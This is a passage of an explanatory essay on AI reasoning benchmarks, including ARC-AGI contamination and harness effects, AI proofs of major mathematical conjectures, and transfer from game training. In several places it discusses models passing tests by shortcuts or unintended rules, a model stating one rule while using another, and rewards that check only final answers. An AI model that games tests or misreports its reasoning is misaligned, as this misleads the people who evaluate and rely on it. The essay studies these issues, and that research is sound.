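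*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading 2026 entries. The entry used an open language model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another then checked and revised their answers. Fitting the model onto the permitted hardware took a lot of engineering, and one selected submission used weights trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. Much of this work was aimed at the competition, but writing a program and testing it against examples is useful for many other problems.

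### Practice on similar puzzles

The foundation itself thinks the first two versions had a weakness. Keeping the puzzles secret stops developers from memorizing the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. A developer can have a language model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most of the secret puzzles will resemble something the model has seen. Chollet had hoped to rule out this kind of extensive practice, but in 2019 no machine could produce good ARC puzzles in bulk.

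The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that this has probably happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC grids as rows of digits, while ARC's display shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The testers' prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. So it had certainly encountered ARC puzzles before, though this doesn't show how much they helped.

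Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried a more direct check. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. GPT-5.2 then scored substantially lower on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and strings of unusual symbols may be harder for a model to read. But a solver that had the intended rule and could read the grid should have scored just as well as before.

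The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) takes the sceptical view in its title. It reports that the startup Poetiq got 75% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with GPT-5.2 by changing the prompt and the code around the model. The foundation's view is more mixed. It thinks models that reason before answering can adapt to new problems to some degree, because otherwise even a lot of practice would not be enough for the secret puzzles. But it thinks they adapt well only in areas where they have plenty of knowledge and a computer can check the answers.

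Very different systems can also get similar scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC's own puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, far above GPT-4o's score on ARC. By Chollet's formula, it may be the more intelligent of the two at these puzzles, since it gained more skill from much less experience. But it can do nothing else, which Chollet's measure allows for because it always applies to a chosen range of tasks. We can infer little about a system's general ability from a 44% score on ARC unless we also know what kind of system it is.

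### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues also looked at how models arrive at their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the output grid and the rule that produced it, and sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended but still fitting the examples, or wrong. They took people's answers from an earlier study.

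In one puzzle the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row, and a person wrote down that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This fits all the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of the digits that happened to stand for the colours, so it could fail if the colours were numbered differently.

With the puzzles given as text, o3 got up to 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But the rules behind the correct grids were quite different:

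| Solver | Correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|
| o3 | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 19% |
| People | about 7% |

A model can state one rule and use another, as Claude did when it explained how it added 36 and 59. Here, though, the model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

The human figure is less certain. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the gap in the table. People also saw pictures while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the digits' order too.

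When the models got pictures instead, o3's share of correct grids fell to 29.2%, even with tools for analysing images, but it stated the intended rule in 40% of cases. It often found the rule but failed to draw the correct grid, so a score can understate a model's grasp of the rules as well as overstate it.

These models date from 2025. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models whose weights anyone can download, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. That share would have been about 63% if the model had either fully grasped or completely missed each rule, and about 1% if its mistakes had been scattered at random. The actual share is between the two, so the model seems to have had many rules only partly right, or to have applied them unreliably.

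Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that puzzles formed groups by the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when they looked different and had different rules. This is good evidence that the models had learned something more abstract than particular puzzles. But the groups mostly didn't match the ideas that ConceptARC's designers had in mind, such as inside and outside, so the models' abstractions were not quite the ones people would use.

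### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

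The designers tried hard to make each game new. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also had a program press keys at random up to a million times to check that it could not win any level beyond the first by luck.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. An earlier trial version, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), counted levels completed and used the number of moves only to break ties. It allowed up to 96,000 moves per game, so a program could get far by trying almost everything. Counting moves penalizes that strategy. It also directly measures part of Chollet's "experience", since every move gives the player some information about the game.

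People could solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1%. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and on 3 September ARC Prize published a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What the different setups change

Astra got that score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. With the foundation's standard harness, Astra got 62.7%. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November also needed an adapted harness.

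OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, so 100% is well above a typical person's score.

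The harness behind the adapted score contains no knowledge of the games. It only lets the model remember its own thoughts, which people can do too, so Constantin (2026) goes too far in crediting the score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The Decoder reports that Chollet has accepted general-purpose settings that companies did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all their customers can use, as long as the settings and costs are stated. The adapted score is the fairer comparison with people, while the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that a future AGI should also be able to manage with the standard setup.

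According to the same analysis, Astra wrote itself notes in a dense shorthand, a bit like algebra, that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. In a separate trial where the testers also let it run code, it built small programs for each game, including one that predicted how guards would move in a maze. People playing the games had no such tools. In the adapted setup without these tools, Astra at its highest reasoning setting still needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to separate people from machines for longer.

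This is impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's measure. The number of moves measures what a player learns during the game, but not what it learned beforehand. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which one model wrote manuals for the 25 public games and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash used them to score 96.42%. Gemini needed few moves because the other model had already made the moves needed to learn the games. Nobody could write such manuals for the secret games, but a company could train a model on thousands of similar ones.

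### Can any fixed test rule out shortcuts?

In principle, no fixed list of questions can block every shortcut, because a machine that holds the answer key will pass, like Block's lookup-table machine. Keeping the questions secret removes this shortcut, but developers can still train a model on similar ones. The foundation now says that secret tasks must differ in kind from all the published examples. That helps, but whether a task is new to a model depends on what its developer trained it on, which the test's designers usually don't know.

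Results across the versions show how much this can matter. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize first tested it. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Both tests use coloured grids and assume the same basic knowledge, so anyone who took the first score as a measure of general ability would have expected a much higher second score. OpenAI showed that some of the gap came from the setup, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploring and planning. But high scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles didn't guarantee the broader ability they were supposed to measure.

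A test can still be useful if shortcuts remain possible. As in the earlier probability example, its value depends on how likely a system without general ability is to pass. A general-purpose model in 2024 was unlikely to get a high ARC score without such ability, and o3's result did come at the start of a large improvement in reasoning that soon showed up in programming and elsewhere. The same score from a program built for the competition would have been much weaker evidence of general ability. The evidence also gets weaker as a test becomes famous, because more developers have a reason to prepare for it.

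Researchers can check for shortcuts afterwards by changing details that shouldn't matter, as Beger and colleagues did with the symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the fact that Astra builds models of the game world, which he had long argued AI needed. But he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize agrees that its games are limited, since they have fixed rules and clear goals. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

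The other option is to keep making new tests. Chollet wrote in 2024 that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He set this standard in advance, so applying it isn't moving the goalposts. The first version of ARC lasted five years. The second lasted fifteen months at most, since Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on it in June 2026, and the third lasted less than six months.

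The shrinking intervals may mean that models are becoming more general, or that companies are getting faster at preparing for tests. Scores from the day a new kind of test appears are better evidence of generality, because nobody has had time to prepare. Models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 the day it appeared, although the standard setup probably held them back. The foundation is now working on tests of open-ended innovation.

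## Mathematics: from specialised provers to general models

ARC puzzles have known answers, so developers can prepare a model for similar puzzles. Mathematics, however, has thousands of unsolved problems. A model can't have memorized a proof that doesn't exist yet, and a computer can check a proof written out in enough detail. This makes mathematics an unusually good test of what machines can do when no answer is known.

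In 2024 the best-known mathematical AI was a specialised system that could only prove theorems. By the end of 2026 general language models had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

### Proof as a game for one player

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem, and Lean displays it as a goal. The user then enters a command, called a tactic. Lean either rejects the tactic or replaces the goal with whatever is left to prove, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. For instance, to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, the user can enter the tactic for induction. Lean then replaces the goal with two smaller ones: that the claim holds for 0, and that if it holds for a number, it also holds for the next.

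DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game in which the position is Lean's list of goals and a move is a tactic (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Because a tactic is a piece of text, there are infinitely many possible tactics, and the program can't list them all as it could list the legal moves in Go. Instead, the network writes a few candidates and the search considers only those.

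The tree search resembles AlphaZero's, with one important change. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it scores the split by the part that looks hardest. Suppose tactic A leaves one goal that should take 12 more steps, while tactic B leaves two goals that should take 4 and 9. Counting the tactic itself as a step, A scores 13 and B scores 10, so the search favours B. If B's second goal turns out to need 15 steps, B's score rises to 16 and the search returns to A. The search treats the hardest remaining goal much as a chess search treats the opponent's best reply.

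People have written far too few Lean proofs to train a strong network. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaProof's network on ordinary text about mathematics and programming, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. For the main stage, a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean, usually in many versions. That produced 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving them, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the network more likely to propose the tactics in it, which helped it prove harder statements.

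For the hardest problems, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trained on them while it kept trying the original. No chess program does this before a move. The mathematician George Pólya similarly advised students in 1945 to try a related problem if they couldn't solve the one in front of them, though a student might try only three or four.

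### Silver in 2024

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants attempt three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of that year's problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. It combines a language model, which suggests extra points to add to the figure, with a rule-based program that works out everything that follows. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

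The systems' speed was less impressive. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that they took minutes on one problem but up to three days on others. People first had to translate the problems into Lean.

Both of the unsolved problems were in combinatorics. One asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with 2,022 hidden monsters. The answer is three. Someone who has found the trick can explain it to a patient child with a drawing, but it is awkward to express in Lean. The machine failed on this problem, although it did better than nearly all the contestants on the one they found hardest.

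AlphaProof also shows that a problem can be extremely difficult without requiring broad ability. It could not read the question in English, discuss its own proof or do anything outside mathematics. In terms of the earlier probability example, a system without general ability could win an Olympiad medal.

### Gold in 2025, without Lean

A year later, two language models, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model, each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit and without a separate program for geometry.

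Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that the company had achieved its result through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, with no method specific to the task. DeepMind had prepared Gemini more directly, giving it a collection of good solutions and some hints about how to approach Olympiad problems. Human contestants also get this kind of help, but it makes the result slightly weaker evidence of what an ordinary version of Gemini could do.

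Specialised provers had improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle, which searches for proofs in Lean, also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. But such results soon became common. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says that basically every frontier model got gold on the last Olympiad. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

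### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Much of the improvement in language models' mathematics has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The best-documented early example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its training worked roughly like this:

1. The model gets a problem with a known answer, such as a contest question whose answer is a whole number.
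2. It writes several attempts, each with its full reasoning.
3. A simple program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Each attempt gets a score, its advantage, that depends on how the rest of the group did.
5. Training makes every token in the attempts with positive scores more likely, and every token in the others less likely. A limit keeps the model from changing too much at once.

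If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For a group of eight attempts, this gives:

| Correct attempts | Average reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
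| 8 | 1 | 0 | |

A lone success on a hard problem gets a large positive score, and a lone failure on an easy one gets a large negative score. If all eight attempts fail, each is exactly average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore depends heavily on a supply of problems of suitable difficulty. This helps to explain the use of variants in AlphaProof, which gave it problems it could solve on the way to one it couldn't. MuZero's video compressor learned from a similar comparison with its own attempts.

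DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero almost entirely in this way, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its success rate on problems from the AIME, an American contest, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its attempts became much longer, and it began to check its work and start again when something looked wrong. Nobody had programmed these habits into it, but training strengthened them because they led to more correct answers.

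The method's weakness is that the program in step 3 checks only the final answer. A correct guess, or a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out, gets the same reward as a sound argument. This is a serious problem for Olympiad questions, where most of the marks are for the proof, so developers need another check for those, such as Lean or a second model that grades the reasoning.

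### What the new method owes to AlphaGo

Hassabis is right to call AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof uses a network to propose moves and estimate their prospects, runs a tree search guided by that network, and trains on its own successes. Several of its developers, including David Silver, Aja Huang and Julian Schrittwieser, had also worked on the Go programs.

His other claim, that Gemini won gold in 2025 with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", is harder to assess. According to DeepMind's announcement, Gemini explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. This is search in a loose sense, but DeepMind mentioned no tree of positions and no network trained to judge unfinished arguments. People also try several approaches to a problem, so doing this isn't enough to show that AlphaGo inspired the method.

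DeepSeek tested the idea more directly by trying to add a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's, which its researchers reported among their failed attempts. A text can continue in far more ways than a game can, and they could not train a network to judge half-finished reasoning reliably. The method that worked is closer to the crude rule the first AlphaGo used in self-play, but it involves no opponent.

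With AlphaProof, DeepMind showed that AlphaGo's methods could be extended to mathematics. Other developers then did as well without the most distinctive of those methods, so general models did not depend on this transfer.

### Open problems in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, they came from an internal version of Astra, the general model that OpenAI released the following month. Finding all ten took about $2,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's prices.

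A much larger release followed on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes it to an unreleased "internal frontier model". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI says 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues put the cost of a typical result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed.

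One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a puzzle in which every dot needs a colour. Each rule links two dots and fixes the second dot's colour for each colour the first might have. If all the rules can be obeyed at once, the puzzle is easy, because choosing a colour for one dot settles the colour of every dot connected to it. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be obeyed at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves an NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists.

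The conjecture matters because it would settle how well computers can approximate the answers to many other problems. One is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

Later that month OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns waves that come to a focus, as light does behind a magnifying glass. It implies that very strong focusing can't last, so at a typical moment the wave is much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to a report in the Chinese technology press, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key to the general proof was a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI had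 the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

The most famous problem of all was the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, when nobody had previously been able to exclude any strip of fixed width. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

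All of these proofs came from general language models, or from people working with them. The companies keep most details of how they train these models private, so the unreleased versions may have had a lot of extra training in mathematics, but they were not theorem provers in AlphaProof's sense. AlphaProof could not work without Lean, whereas OpenAI's model wrote its papers in prose, and 42% of the October problems also came with a Lean proof as a check.

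Lean verifies the proof of a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the conjecture people had in mind. Leech and colleagues see little room for such a mismatch in the zeta function result, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Most of the other papers had no complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

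### Familiar tricks and an alien code

Only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so most of the evidence about how the model works is in the proofs themselves.

Some of the solutions look like very well-informed human mathematics. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometrical object with another from a different field. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that it turned up in the solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls those solutions deeply creative. According to Leech and colleagues, the contribution stated in the proof about the zeta function is making two existing methods compatible.

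The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture made a different impression on Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward one for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in the blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She says the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction, and she calls it "some alien craziness". She still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

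The two reactions suggest where some of the model's strength comes from, though they don't show what steps it went through. A person who knows Sauer's trick is unlikely also to know the two distant fields where it was needed, but training on most of the mathematical literature exposes a model to all three. Researchers once expected that success at a narrow task, chess, would lead to general ability. Nearly the reverse happened here, with broad training leading to success at narrow tasks.

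### Does AI mostly find counterexamples?

One exception is enough to refute a claim about every object of some kind, and a computer can try a vast number of candidates without understanding why one of them works. If AI mainly disproved conjectures, one might therefore suspect that it relied on this shortcut. But checking objects one at a time can't prove a claim about infinitely many of them.

In August there was some reason for this suspicion. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, pointed out that language models could also prove difficult statements, but that they had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He added that if the models were better than everyone at all aspects of mathematics, they would already have produced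 many more results, given their speed.

Gowers also showed that "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Everyone rightly regards this as a theorem, because the work lay in proving something about all the odd numbers beyond some *N*. But one could also say that he found a counterexample, a value of *N* that refutes the claim "for every number *N*, there is a larger odd number that is not the sum of three primes".

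The October results came eight weeks after Gowers wrote, and they don't fit the suspicion. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. In December djbinder compared AI with people on the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Borderline cases like Vinogradov's could change these figures a little, but only a large change would show that AI depends on counterexamples more than people do.

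According to the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Before that, the most resolved in a single year was four.

### Solving a problem without understanding it

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, before the October release, presents a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solving them as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for insight. When people solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which others discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will bypass this process.

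The declaration's argument resembles the one about chess, but it concerns what mathematicians understand rather than what the machine does. A proof that no one has understood may still contain excellent ideas, so the argument is much stronger as a case for how companies should behave than as evidence of how capable their models are.

The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that hardly any of the proofs seemed to have been understood by a human yet. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. One of those manuscripts disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain computations must be, on which hundreds of papers rely. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three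 people who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to lead efforts to understand why it is false.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept results such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He is right about the precedent, though that proof took decades, and its authors understood their own parts of it. AI can also help explain mathematics. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of two central properties in the Unique Games paper, she asked Astra, which assembled one from claims scattered throughout the text.

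### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, AI agents carried out AI research projects and wrote papers about them, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models.

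Mathematics is among the easiest kinds of serious intellectual work to check. On this view, we can learn little from progress there about work such as deciding which drug to develop, where people may wait ten years to find out whether they chose well, or may never find out.

The October papers offer a small test, because mathematics also has open-ended parts. A paper has to be clear as well as correct, and no program can certify its clarity. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help, and she found its citations often irrelevant. The model proved a conjecture that no expert had been able to prove, but explained it worse than a competent graduate student would, so this single paper shows the pattern Kapoor and colleagues describe. People had also chosen all 4,000 problems, so the release doesn't show whether the model can tell which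 questions are worth asking.

The boundary can move, however. In 2024, written proofs in English were beyond it, because only Lean could check AlphaProof's work. A year later, models were writing such proofs at gold-medal level.

One reply to Mitchell's list of fallacies, from 2021, anticipated much of this. Mitchell had warned that tasks people find easy, such as folding laundry, are often hard for machines. The reply was that the reverse is also true. Chess and Go had seemed to need deep intelligence but proved easy for machines, so mathematics and physics might too. Someone objected that chess and Go are finite games with a fixed set of pieces, while mathematics and physics have no such limits.

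The reply was right about mathematics and the objection wrong, at least for solving problems that people have already stated. It mattered less that the games are finite than that their results are exact and easy to check, which is also true of proofs. Physics is a harder case, because finding out whether a theory describes the world usually means building an apparatus and waiting for the result. OpenAI's announcements in October included a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a consistent mathematical object, but that is the part of physics most like mathematics.

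## Does training on games improve reasoning elsewhere?

Researchers can measure a language model on many tasks, train it on a narrow game, and measure it again. Any improvement on the tasks it wasn't trained on is called transfer. This experiment wasn't possible with Deep Blue or AlphaGo, which could play only chess and Go respectively.

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether training language models on games improves their reasoning elsewhere. Most report that practice at simple games raises scores in mathematics, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the games.

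### From poker to mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each poker player puts in one chip, gets one card, and may bet one more chip. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if the opponent has the jack and loses two if the opponent has the king. If *p* is the probability of the king, then on average calling is worth

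2(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 2 − 4*p*

This is better than −1 whenever *p* is below 75%. Working through the cases and weighing them by probability is also useful in mathematics.

The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and played both sides, as in AlphaGo's self-play. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, minus its recent average reward for that game and side, because moving first is often an advantage. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

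Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
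| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. Training on poker alone raised the smallest model to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games together. The two models at the bottom, which had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length, gained the least. A base model often doesn't lay out its reasoning or finish with a clear answer, and almost any training that rewards doing so might help.

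The result has partly held up. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran the official SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the same eight tests, the average rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points rather than the original 10.5. They seem to have trained for much less time, about 30 GPU-hours compared with about 200, which may explain some of the difference. But even before training, the same model scored 65.8% on one mathematics test in their setup and 73.4% in Liu and colleagues', so the way researchers run a test can change scores about as much as the training does.

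### From Snake to visual mathematics

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images as well as text, on 36,000 examples of each of two games. In the first, a version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 by 10 board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In the second, Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and has to say whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

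| Test | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| University-level questions in many subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% |

The largest gain, on the block scenes, is probably not specific to games. MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers trained on mathematics, scored 79.3% on those scenes. The original model apparently had most of the ability it needed, and either kind of training helped it use that ability.

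The mathematics gain is smaller, and most of it depended on advice in the Snake instructions about how to think. This advice already included some mathematics, such as calculating the distance to each apple. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics score from 47.7% to 49.4% with the advice, but only to 48.0% without it.

### Rewarding answers at random

Higher test scores after training call for caution more generally, because scores can rise even when the training rewards answers at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points. It rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 24.1 when they rewarded only incorrect ones.

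A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already. Shao and colleagues found that it often wrote its reasoning as computer code, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Even a rise to 100% would have added only about 11.5 percentage points if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, so the increase in code use explains at most about half of the gain.

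A later version of *Spurious Rewards* suggests that random rewards strengthen a habit because training limits how much the model can change at once. The limit is proportional to a token's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 90% could fall to 72% before the limit stopped it, but it can never reach the upper limit of 108% because a probability can't exceed 100%. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the limit blocks only some of the downward pushes, so the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write.

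*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that the Qwen models had already seen the test questions in training. One of Shao and colleagues' results fits this. On the 2024 AIME contest, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was held too late to be in the model's training data, rewards that didn't use correct answers added at most 4.5 points.

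In most other model families, including Llama, random rewards did little or made the model worse. Results from Qwen models alone are therefore weak evidence that a particular kind of training works, and most of the game experiments use Qwen models. Some of them do test for this problem:

- Xie and colleagues trained a copy of their model on Snake with randomly chosen "best" and "worst" moves. Its average on visual mathematics, geometry and block scenes was 49.4%, compared with 49.1% before training and 62.3% with the correct moves.
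- *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on artificial logic problems, which also improved its results on other tasks. Rewards unrelated to correctness did not reproduce the improvement, and neither did imitating correct proofs.
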